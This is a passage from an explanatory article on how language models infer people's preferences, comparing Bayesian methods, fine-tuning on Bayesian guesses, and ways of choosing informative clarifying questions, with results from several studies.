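| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
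| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The 720 people who played the assistant improved more than most models, but they also fell far short of the program. They often relied on a simple guess, such as that the traveller wanted the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models often do the same.

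A model could score above the program's 81%, because the program recommends the flight with the best average score, which is not always the one that ranks highest under most of the remaining rules. But this can't explain why four of the eight models gained two points or less from four more rounds of evidence. The smaller Gemma model also didn't improve with 30 rounds, with instructions to reason step by step, or with plain numbers in place of descriptions such as "2 hr 30 min".

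Qiu and colleagues also tried to measure what this model had inferred. They asked it to rate the traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5 and recorded the probability it gave to each rating. When they used these probabilities to calculate recommendations, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%, so the model had picked up some information that it wasn't using. Even when they described the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the preferences to the model, its direct recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

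In one conversation they examined in detail, the model kept giving high probabilities to preferences that the traveller's choices had ruled out. It hadn't committed to a single rule, but its uncertainty wasn't useful because the evidence didn't reduce it.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably much better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks at an earlier framework that kept the probabilities outside the model and used the model only to estimate how likely a yes or no answer would be if a given hypothesis were true. Current models could get the same effect without the framework by updating the probabilities themselves in the prompt.

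### Learning from an uncertain teacher

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 conversations with simulated travellers. In one version of these conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant and were often wrong, especially in early rounds.

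The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The models trained only on flights, so the hotel and shopping results measure transfer to new tasks.

| Task | Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
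| Hotels | Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Bayesian guesses worked better as training material in every row, although the difference for Qwen on shopping was not statistically significant. The hotel task closely resembles the flight task, with four features such as price and distance from the centre. The shopping task is a harder test. It uses descriptions of real products, and a simulated shopper might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. A Bayesian Assistant would be hard to write for this task because the possible preferences are too varied to list. Models trained directly on shopping did better still, at 81% to 84%, but a company often won't have such data.

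The two-feature example suggests why a model can learn more from wrong recommendations than from right ones. After a traveller chooses A, nine rules remain possible, and the evidence doesn't show which is correct. If the model trains on correct answers from all nine travellers, its training data contains six choices of E and three of D after the same evidence. Each D trains it to make a choice that it had no basis for predicting. The Bayesian Assistant recommends E all nine times, so each of its guesses reflects all the remaining rules, whereas a correct answer reflects only one traveller's rule.

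With enough data, a model trained on correct answers should also learn that E is right two thirds of the time, so the advantage of Bayesian guesses should shrink as the training set grows. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they used more examples, so this may not be the whole explanation.

The researchers ruled out two other explanations for why the Bayesian Assistant's guesses were better training data than correct answers. One was that occasional errors help simply by preventing the model from memorising its training data. Random errors should then help too, but a Gemma model trained on correct answers with 40% of them randomly replaced by wrong ones reached only 45%. The other was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on a correct prior, since the simulated travellers were spread evenly over the 624 rules. To test this, the researchers gave the program a prior based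 on Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, and then the opposite of that prior. Models trained on its guesses still reached 71% and 66% respectively, compared with 61% for correct answers.

The trained models also benefited from more informative choices, while the original Gemma did not. When the researchers selected sets of flights that revealed more about the traveller, the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect and both trained versions of Gemma improved, especially the one trained on Bayesian guesses.

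### What the trained models represent

A model could learn to imitate the Bayesian Assistant without keeping track of what the traveller might want. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) checked for this by examining the internals of the same fine-tuned models, focusing on Gemma. The Gemma version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers.

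They first used probes, simple statistical models trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. Here, that quantity was the probability the Bayesian Assistant calculated for each possible weight of a feature. In both trained versions, the probes could recover these probabilities from about layers 15 to 25 of the network's 42. The probes were more accurate on the version trained on Bayesian guesses, and found almost nothing in the original Gemma.

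A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the information to see whether the model's recommendations changed. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as low prices, and blended this average into its activity during a new conversation. If the model relied on the information, its recommendation should change whenever the Bayesian Assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

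Finally, they swapped the averages between the two versions:

| Model receiving the edit | With its own averages | With the other version's averages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.52 | 0.61 |

After the swap, both versions scored 0.61. If they had differed only in how accurately they represented the traveller's preferences, the swap should have exchanged their scores. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have improved both the representation and the model's use of it. A separate calculation also indicates that the version trained on correct answers didn't fully use the information it held. When the researchers put the probes' probabilities into the Bayesian Assistant's formula, agreement rose by 0.09 for that version, but by only 0.02 for the other.

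For the swap, Tsvilodub and colleagues chose where to make the edits by testing the version trained on Bayesian guesses. The other version may use its information at a different point in the network, in which case 0.52 would understate how much that version relies on it. The effect was weaker in Llama and almost absent in Qwen, even though Bayesian teaching had improved both models' recommendations.

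The probes and the 1-to-5 ratings are also limited because they examine one feature at a time. The manager's two marks leave six lists. Four require shortness, four require an apology, and every list requires at least one of the two. Taken separately, each feature has a two-thirds probability of being required. Treating these probabilities as independent would give a 1/9 probability that she requires neither, which her marks have ruled out. A model could therefore represent each feature correctly without representing that at least one of them must matter.

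A model can recommend a good flight and still be overconfident in its choice. On average, the two trained versions assigned probabilities of 0.74 and 0.72 to the flight they chose, compared with 0.46 for the Bayesian Assistant. The exact gap depends on a setting that converts the Assistant's scores into probabilities. Some overconfidence is unsurprising, because the training conversations contained only the recommended flight, not how close the alternatives were. Even so, the version trained on Bayesian guesses tended to be less certain when the Assistant was, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other version.

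In the film task of *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a model learns to write down its estimate of the user's eight weights, then every film's score under those weights, before it makes a recommendation. A user could inspect and correct this record. But the model writes only the average for each weight, so a user who certainly doesn't care about a feature looks the same as one who may love it or hate it.

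### Knowing the person but not what they will like

The gap between inferring a preference and using it also appears in Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, who tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest task shows a model up to 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and asks it to predict the next. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is:

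P(heads) = (1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, the correct estimate is 16/22, or 73%. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but when the evidence was skewed they frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%, even though the correct figure was still moderate. If the manager approved 15 of 20 apologetic replies, software with the same tendency might infer that she always wants an apology.

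In the second task, the researchers sorted users of MovieLens, a film-rating service, into four types with different tastes. They told each model how common the types were and gave it each type's average rating for each of 50 films, with the titles and genres disguised. The model then saw one user's ratings of those films, identified the user's type and predicted the user's rating of another film.

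The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Error about the user's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

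The larger models were better at identifying the type, but their rating predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. Part of this gap arises because the Bayesian calculation included each type's rating of the final film, which the models were not given. Even a model that identified the user's type with certainty would have had to estimate that rating from films with similar disguised features.

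This doesn't explain why the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, since both had the same information. Overconfidence may be the reason. Suppose the Bayesian probabilities for one to five stars are 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. A model that gives every rating 20% has an error of 15, but one that gives 100% to three stars, the most likely rating, has an error of 70. A small model could therefore score well by giving every rating a similar probability, without inferring anything about the person's preferences.

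A third task gives some evidence that missing information is not the only problem. Simulated patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms, and the models judged how urgent each case was. By the middle of the conversation, the best models assigned a probability of about 0.8 to the patient's actual reporting style, but their errors about urgency hardly fell as the conversation went on. Adding a model's own best guess about the patient's style to its prompt reduced these errors for several models. In the film task, a similar reminder about the user's type produced smaller and less consistent improvements.

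### Where the simulated travellers differ from people

The flight task allows exact comparison because it fixes things that are usually unknown, such as the complete list of features that matter, which the assistant is given. If a real traveller avoided a particular airline, the Bayesian Assistant would have to attribute those choices to price, duration, stops or departure time, and might become confident in the wrong explanation. The shopping results suggest that training on a fixed list can still help when the features have to be picked out of ordinary text, but those simulated shoppers also had fixed goals.

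The scoring formula also restricts which preferences can be represented. With a single weight for departure time, it can represent a traveller who prefers the earliest flight or the latest one, but not one who prefers to leave at ten in the morning. Nor can it represent the manager who likes short replies except when the company offers a refund, because a weight for shortness adds the same amount to every short reply, whether or not it offers a refund.

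Real people also don't choose as reliably as the simulated travellers. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences about flights and then choose one flight from each of five sets of three. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, although they were asked to be consistent. Some of the mismatches may be due to the formula rather than carelessness, since it can't represent a rule such as a firm limit on price.

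The Bayesian Assistant handles such choices badly, because a single one can make it rule out the correct rule. With these 500 people, the models trained on its guesses did better than it did. In simulations, the trained Gemma was also more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant when 10% to 60% of choices were random errors. A program that allowed for mistakes might have done as well as the trained models.

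The unmodified models were surprisingly accurate for real people from the first round, because most travellers want cheap flights and the models' default predictions already reflected that. But the models didn't become more accurate as they saw more of a person's choices, and the original Gemma was less accurate for simulated travellers whose preferences differed more from its default predictions.

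The task also did not let the models ask questions to resolve their uncertainty. The prompt that Tsvilodub and colleagues reproduce tells the assistant to use its best judgement if unsure and not to say that it needs more information.

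## Which question narrows the possibilities most

A clarifying query is any question an assistant asks a person to narrow down the candidate rules. It may be about a single reply, a choice between two replies, or a general principle. Its value depends on which rules each possible answer would eliminate.

Suppose the six lists that fit the manager's marks are equally likely, and the software can ask for her verdict on one more reply. The table shows how many lists would accept each kind of reply and how much information her answer would bring on average. (None of the six lists requires a refund, so refunds make no difference.)

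| Reply | Lists that accept it | Lists that reject it | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ornate, apologetic | 3 | 3 | 1 bit |
| Short, plain, no apology | 2 | 4 | 0.92 bits |
| Long, plain, apologetic | 2 | 4 | 0.92 bits |
| Short, ornate, no apology | 1 | 5 | 0.65 bits |
| Long, ornate, apologetic | 1 | 5 | 0.65 bits |
| Short, plain, apologetic | 6 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Long, ornate, no apology | 0 | 6 | 0 bits |

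A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the six lists are equally likely, asking her about the short, ornate, apologetic reply gives one bit, because three lists remain whether she accepts or rejects it. Asking about a reply with all three features would give no information, because every list accepts it.

### Calculating the expected gain

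Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the candidate rules have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of N equally likely rules is log₂ N bits, so the six lists have an entropy of 2.58 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer. If we ask the manager about the short, plain reply with no apology, there is a one-third chance that she calls it good, which leaves two lists (1 bit), and a two-thirds chance that she calls it bad, which leaves four (2 bits). The average entropy after her answer is 1.67 bits, so the expected gain is 0.92 bits.

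A particular answer can provide more or less information than expected. Before the manager made her second mark, eight lists still fit, and two of them accepted the reply she was judging, so the expected gain was 0.81 bits. "Good" would have provided 2 bits, but she said "bad", which removed only two lists and provided 0.42 bits.

Another way to calculate the expected gain is often easier. The joint entropy of the rule and the answer is the same whichever of them the software learns first, so:

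H(rule) − H(rule | answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | rule)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the expected information gain. The right side is the uncertainty about her answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if her rule were known. Both sides equal a quantity called mutual information.

If the manager never slips, her rule determines her answer, so the last term is zero and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. If one answer in ten is wrong, the last term is 0.47 bits. The even split then gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the split of two to four gives 0.48. A reply that all six lists accept still gives no information, because a "bad" could only be a slip.

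### Halving and its limits

In the worst case, identifying one of N rules takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no questions, because k questions have at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers and each rule needs its own sequence. Reaching this limit requires every question to split the remaining rules in half.

The original 16 lists allow this. A reply with every feature except one is good unless the manager's list requires the missing feature, so four such replies, each missing a different feature, identify the list.

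The six remaining lists need up to three questions, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four lists. Starting with the even split takes 2.67 questions on average. So does starting with a split of two and four, because the group of four then splits evenly twice. Choosing the most informative next question therefore doesn't always shorten the whole series. Nowak (2009) notes in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* that finding the best series is computationally intractable in general, so most methods choose one question at a time.

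Even when every question halves the number of possible rules, finding the right one can take many questions. The manager has marked two of the 16 replies, so if any labelling of the replies counts as a rule, 2¹⁴ rules fit her marks. Asking about an unmarked reply halves that number, which gives the software one bit. It needs 14 bits, so she would have to mark all 14 remaining replies.

In other cases, no question comes close to an even split. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers concepts with a single member. If the manager accepts exactly one of the 16 replies, each answer of "bad" removes only one candidate, so the software may need 15 questions instead of four. With 20 features, it might need 1,048,575 questions instead of 20.

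Other kinds of questions avoid this problem. The software could ask her for a reply she would accept, which would settle the matter at once. Angluin also describes a strategy where the learner proposes a complete rule and asks for a counterexample. The proposed rule accepts whatever more than half of the remaining candidates accept. If it is wrong, the counterexample rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, so about log₂ N proposals are enough.

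For the six lists, the software would propose accepting only short, plain, apologetic replies. If the manager requires only an apology, she might object that a long, ornate apology is fine too. That example eliminates the other five lists. The strategy requires her to check a whole rule and find an exception. When an expert can't do this, Angluin suggests testing the rule on randomly chosen cases.

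Nowak worked out when questions about single items are enough. He studied generalised binary search, which always asks about the item that splits the remaining rules most evenly. It needs only a constant times log N questions if two conditions hold:

- Some mix of items exists in which every rule accepts a fair share and rejects a fair share.
- A series of small steps connects any item to any other, with only a few rules changing their verdict at each step.

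So if most rules accept one item and most reject another, some item between the two must divide the rules fairly evenly, unless few rules are left.

Suppose the manager accepts replies up to some maximum length, and there are 1,024 possible limits. Ten questions will find the limit, because each can halve the range. But suppose she wants replies in one of 100 narrow bands, such as 141 to 150 words. Asking about individual replies may then take 99 questions, because each reply she rejects rules out only one band. If the software can ask questions such as "Is your preferred length under 500 words?", it needs at most seven.

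### When the person can only guess

Software may be unable to predict a person's answer because it doesn't know their preference, or because the person is guessing. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it demonstrates speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 and asks which is better. Nobody can tell these speeds apart, so the answer reveals almost nothing.

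This can happen with volume removal, a popular method that tries to remove as much probability as possible from the candidate rules. A question that asks the person to choose between two options scores highest when the software considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible score. They explain that the method works in practice only because the search for the best pair often stops at a more useful pair.

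Mutual information avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. Suppose the manager's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and she gives either shortness or apologies a weight of 2 and ignores the other. Both possibilities are equally likely.

| Pair of replies | Chance she picks the first if she values shortness | Chance she picks the first if she values apologies | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty if the software knew her weights | Information gain |
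|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical replies | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Short without apology, long with apology | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Short with apology, long without apology | 88% | 88% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first two pairs the same score, but only the second pair helps the software learn her weights.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 random sets of preferences. Mutual information led to faster learning on all four. They then tested the methods with 15 people on a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and with 12 people on a real robot arm, using 15 questions from each method. People found the mutual-information questions easier. In the two simulations, the researchers also asked people to compare the resulting behaviour, and people preferred the behaviour learned with mutual information.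 *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage.

The calculation depends on an accurate model of when people guess. If the model wrongly predicts that the manager can tell two replies apart, the software may still ask her to choose between them.

### When the rules are sentences

These calculations need a list of candidate rules, but a request in ordinary language can have too many readings to list. Recent methods use a language model to write down some of them.

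Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, give the example of someone who asks for a function to search for an item in a list, and who may want the item's position or just "true" or "false". Their method repeats six steps:

1. The language model writes a sample of solutions that meet the requirements so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. It works out the answer to each question for every sampled solution. For code, a computer can run the programs to find out.
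4. The method scores each question by the entropy of those answers, minus any cost of asking.
5. It puts the highest-scoring question to the person.
6. It adds the answer to the requirements and starts again.

Suppose the model has sampled 20 animals in a game of 20 Questions. A question scores 1 bit if its answer is "yes" for ten of them, but only 0.72 bits if its answer is "yes" for four. A question with more than two possible answers can score higher, up to 2 bits if it splits the animals evenly among four answers. But the person may have to read more options before answering.

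The method gives every sampled solution the same weight, because the language model's probabilities may not match what this person wants. It also assumes the person always answers correctly.

Kobalczyk and colleagues expected language models to be better at writing solutions than at judging which question would separate those solutions. They tested this with a ten-question version of 20 Questions that used 15 animals as answers, though the model could guess any animal. The model then ranked ten animals from most to least likely, scoring 10 if the right one came first and 0 if it was missing. The table compares four ways of choosing questions.

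| Model | One question from a plain prompt | Model picks from five | Most even split of five | Split weighted by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Choosing the question with the most even split did best with every model, but with GPT-4o mini it barely beat letting the model pick the question. Weighting by the model's probabilities did worse than a plain prompt with two of the three models, possibly because the probabilities were too high for familiar animals, which led to questions that separated those animals.

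*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* also reports tests on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. The model asked four questions about what a program should do. It either proposed a test case for the user to confirm or reject, or gave an input and asked for the correct output. The table shows how many of the resulting programs passed hidden tests.

| Problems and model | Confirm a test, plain prompt | Confirm a test, most even split | Give the output, plain prompt | Give the output, most even split |
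|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o mini | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that their method helps more capable models less. That is true on HumanEval, where the last two figures for GPT-4o mini are almost equal. But on APPS, the advantage was larger for GPT-4o mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results don't show whether current models still need the extra calculation.

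The programming tests were also unusually favourable. A correct program supplied the answers, so they were never wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the model extra worked examples, which can help even when a task isn't ambiguous.

Later methods represent the possible readings differently. *CLAIM* (2026) groups candidate answers by meaning before it calculates their entropy, so different wordings of one answer don't count as separate possibilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the model uses its current list of guesses to propose up to 15 questions. Once only two guesses remain, it asks about one of them directly.

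### Asking about products and articles

The same approach can identify a preference among products. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tested it on 150 shopping tasks. Each had ten products of the same type, such as phone cases, and a simulated shopper who wanted one of them. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions at a time and judged which answers would fit each product. The method then asked the question with the highest expected information gain.

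The formal method was compared with a plain prompt and with ReAct, a prompting method in which the model first reasons about what to ask. All three used the same procedure to pick the final product. The formal method was no better after one question, but after three it found the right product more often than the others did after four. Three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible sequences, so even perfect questions would identify the right one of ten products at most 80% of the time.

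On the fourth question, the plain prompt gained more information than the formal method. But the formal method had already gained more from the earlier questions, and little was left to find out. The shopper was also GPT-4, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a real person's answers.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested their system, OPEN, with real people. OPEN predicts which news articles someone would rather read. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A Bayesian model then keeps a range of possible weights for each feature. It chooses the most informative comparison between two options, each with two of the ten features. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question with example articles.

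About 40 people used each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues measured how much the predictions improved during the conversation, giving more credit for early improvement.

OPEN did best overall when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. Its comparisons also worked better than GPT-4's when the same Bayesian model made the predictions. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions from a plain prompt worked far better than comparisons from either OPEN or GPT-4.

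A likely reason is that a free answer can convey several preferences at once, while a choice between two options conveys at most one bit. OPEN's Bayesian model can't use free answers, so its overall success depended on making better predictions from less informative questions. But some people complained that the chatbot asking the open-ended questions kept repeating itself, and one felt that it had its own "agenda".

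### When the right rule is missing

A question's expected information gain depends on which rules the software has listed. If the manager's rule isn't among them, the calculation can look normal and still lead to the wrong conclusion.

Suppose again that she accepts any reply that is short or apologetic, a rule that no list can express. The software first asks about the short, ornate, apologetic reply. She calls it good, which leaves the lists "short", "apologises" and "short, apologises". The software then asks about a short, ornate reply with no apology. She calls that good too, which leaves only "short".

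Her two answers have removed all 2.58 bits of uncertainty, leaving the software with only one rule, which is wrong about every long apologetic reply. Asking her about one of those replies would reveal the mistake. But with no other rules to rule out, every question has an expected gain of zero, so the software stops asking.

A language model can miss a rule in the same way. If the right rule has a 10% chance of appearing in each independent sample, 20 samples will miss it 12% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will miss it 82% of the time. The model is therefore most likely to miss the right rule for people with unusual preferences.

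Kobalczyk and colleagues sample again after each answer, which helps. When they tested questions on a separate list of 500 animals, those chosen using only 20 sampled animals narrowed the list more than those from a plain prompt. A question can therefore be useful even if the right answer isn't in the current sample, as long as a later sample includes it.

The shopping tests couldn't reveal this problem, because the product the shopper wanted was always on the list. OPEN is more prone to it because, like the Bayesian Assistant in the flight task, it uses a fixed set of features.

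*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) tests a method for inferring hidden rules in a version of the game Zendo. The player sees one scene of coloured blocks that fits the rule, builds seven more to test ideas, and then judges whether eight new scenes fit it. The method keeps a small pool of possible rules written as sentences. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit the results worst.

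The method scored 6.55 out of 8 when it chose experiments by expected information gain, 5.84 when it chose them at random, and 4.72 when the language model chose them by itself. It scored 6.01 when it generated the rules in one batch and didn't revise them after each experiment. Human players averaged 5.26.

Writing rules as sentences also let the method learn rules that cannot be expressed in the formal language earlier researchers had designed for the game. In a further test, it learned one such rule, "the majority of blocks is red", in 30% to 40% of attempts, about as often as people did.

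Revising the rules requires some sign that they are wrong. In Bayes' rule, that sign is a low P(marks), which occurs when every listed rule predicts the person's answers badly. The posteriors still add up to 1 in that case, so software that checks only the posteriors will not detect the problem.

Scores from a language model can also make one reading look like a clear winner when none fits well. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model lists several readings of a question and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the user's answer. If every reading scored 1 or 2, one could still win clearly on relative weight, but the low scores would be the reason to look for another reading.

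The software also has to ask questions that could prove its remaining rules wrong, which it can do by checking replies at random. After the two questions above, 12 replies are still unmarked, including four long apologetic ones that the manager accepts but that don't fit the rule "short". Checking three of the 12 at random would turn up at least one of those four about 75% of the time.

Nowak proposes a similar safeguard, which divides the questions into thirds. The learner uses the first third for binary search and the second on random items, and picks the rule that does best on each. It uses the last third on items where the two chosen rules disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes. This stops the learner from relying on a badly chosen series of questions, but it can only find the best rule on the list.

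Allowing for slips makes a missing rule harder to notice. Suppose the manager accepts a long, ornate, apologetic reply in a random check. If the software allows for no slips, no list fits all five of her answers, which shows that something is wrong. If it allows for one wrong answer in ten, three lists each fit four of the five: "short", "apologises" and the empty list. At that rate, five answers contain at least one slip 41% of the time, so the mismatch isn't suspicious.

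The software can check whether the three answers counted as slips really were slips by asking those questions again. If the manager gives the same answers, they probably weren't, and her rule is probably missing from the list. The software could then ask an open question, such as why she accepts both a short reply without an apology and a long one with an apology. If she can explain, her answer could supply the missing rule.

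## Which questions people can answer

Expected information gain shows which answers would help the software most, but the manager may be unable to give them. How easily she can answer depends partly on the form of the question.

### Four ways to ask about the same uncertainty

Take again the six equally likely lists that fit her marks. The software could ask her about them in four ways.

| Form of question | Example | Expected information |
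|---|---|---|
| Judge a made-up case | Is this short, ornate, apologetic reply good? | 1 bit |
| Choose between two options | Which is better, this short, plain reply with no apology or this long, plain one with an apology? | 0.67 bits |
| Yes or no about a principle | Does a good reply have to use plain words? | 1 bit |
| Answer openly | What makes a reply good? | Up to 2.58 bits |

The questions about the ornate reply and about plain words divide the six lists the same way, because she will reject the reply if plain words are on her list and accept it otherwise. To judge the reply, she only has to read it and notice her reaction. To answer the question about the principle, she has to imagine the replies she might accept, consider whether any are ornate, and understand "plain" as the software does. But her verdict on a single reply is easier to misread. If she rejects it for an unrelated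 reason, the software will wrongly conclude that she requires plain words.

The choice between two replies works well if she requires shortness or an apology but not both. If she requires both, as two of the six lists do, she would reject both replies and, if forced to choose, pick at random, which reduces the expected information from 1 bit to 0.67. If she can also answer "neither", each of the three answers is equally likely and leaves two lists, so the same question provides 1.58 bits.

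A complete answer to the open question would identify her list and might mention something that no list includes, such as tone. But people often leave things out. If she says only "it should apologise", four lists still fit, because she may have other requirements she didn't mention.

Cases and pairs suit a preference that she feels but can't put into words, because she can react to them without explaining why. But the examples have to vary in whatever causes the feeling. If replies sound cold to her because they open with company policy, and the software varies only their length and apologies, her answers will seem inconsistent.

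### Five minutes of questions from GPT-4

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues tested three of these forms, leaving out choices between pairs. They call their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE), which means that a language model writes its own questions and adapts them to earlier answers. The experiment dates from 2023 and involved 388 people, each assigned to one method and one of three subjects:

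- which online articles they would like to read
- when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread
- which strings of text look like valid email addresses

GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes, using made-up cases, yes-or-no questions or open questions. Other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences. For preferences about articles, two more groups labelled existing examples, chosen either at random or to cover varied topics. Each group had 19 to 31 people.

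Everyone then judged a set of new items. GPT-4 used each person's earlier answers to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each item. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much this score improved after each minute of questioning, so a method got more credit for learning quickly. People's answers to the new items varied enough to leave plenty of room for questioning to improve the predictions, with an average entropy of 0.77 bits, equivalent to a split of about 77% to 23%.

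| Subject | Compared with no information about the person | Compared with written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three forms of question were significantly better | Yes-or-no questions were better |
| Stealing bread | All three forms were significantly better | Yes-or-no questions were ahead, but the groups were too small to establish a difference |
| Email addresses | Only made-up cases were significantly better | Yes-or-no questions were better |

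Open questions worked especially well for articles, where they significantly outperformed both kinds of example labelling. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information. The difference may be due to chance, but some people also described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

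Yes-or-no questions succeeded partly because people could type whatever they liked, and some gave reasons. For example, when asked whether someone who can afford bread may steal it when the shop is closed, one person answered no and revealed a principle by explaining that the thief would damage the shop.

People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and they found made-up cases and yes-or-no questions particularly easy. They gave the questions higher ratings for raising issues they hadn't considered when the subject was bread or email addresses than when it was articles. Li and colleagues attribute this to trickier edge cases in the first two subjects.

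People who wrote descriptions tended to overestimate how much they had covered. After they saw the test items, their average rating for coverage, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread. The manager might similarly write "keep it short" and realise only later that she wouldn't send a one-line reply to a bereaved customer.

Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and would probably ask better questions and make better use of the answers. The findings about effort and overconfidence depend less on the model. Handa and colleagues later added choices between pairs in their tests of OPEN. Studies from 2026 have tried to make answering easier by telling people what to look at or showing them what the system has inferred so far.

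### Telling people what to look at

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the fact that people can't attend to everything at once when they teach. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a bystander. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, their earlier work, detected such gaps and asked the person for another demonstration. The new method asks the person to choose between two movements instead:

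1. The robot examines how much each feature varies in the demonstrations. A person who is thinking about the laptop will keep the cup away from it fairly consistently, while the distance to a forgotten bystander will vary more. A language model also judges ten times whether each feature matters for the task, and the majority decides. This sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant.
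2. The robot builds a new prior over the weights. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. For neglected features it discards the evidence from the demonstrations and uses a flat prior, which favours no weight over any other.
3. The robot picks the pair of movements with the highest expected information gain. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the two movements tend to differ in those.
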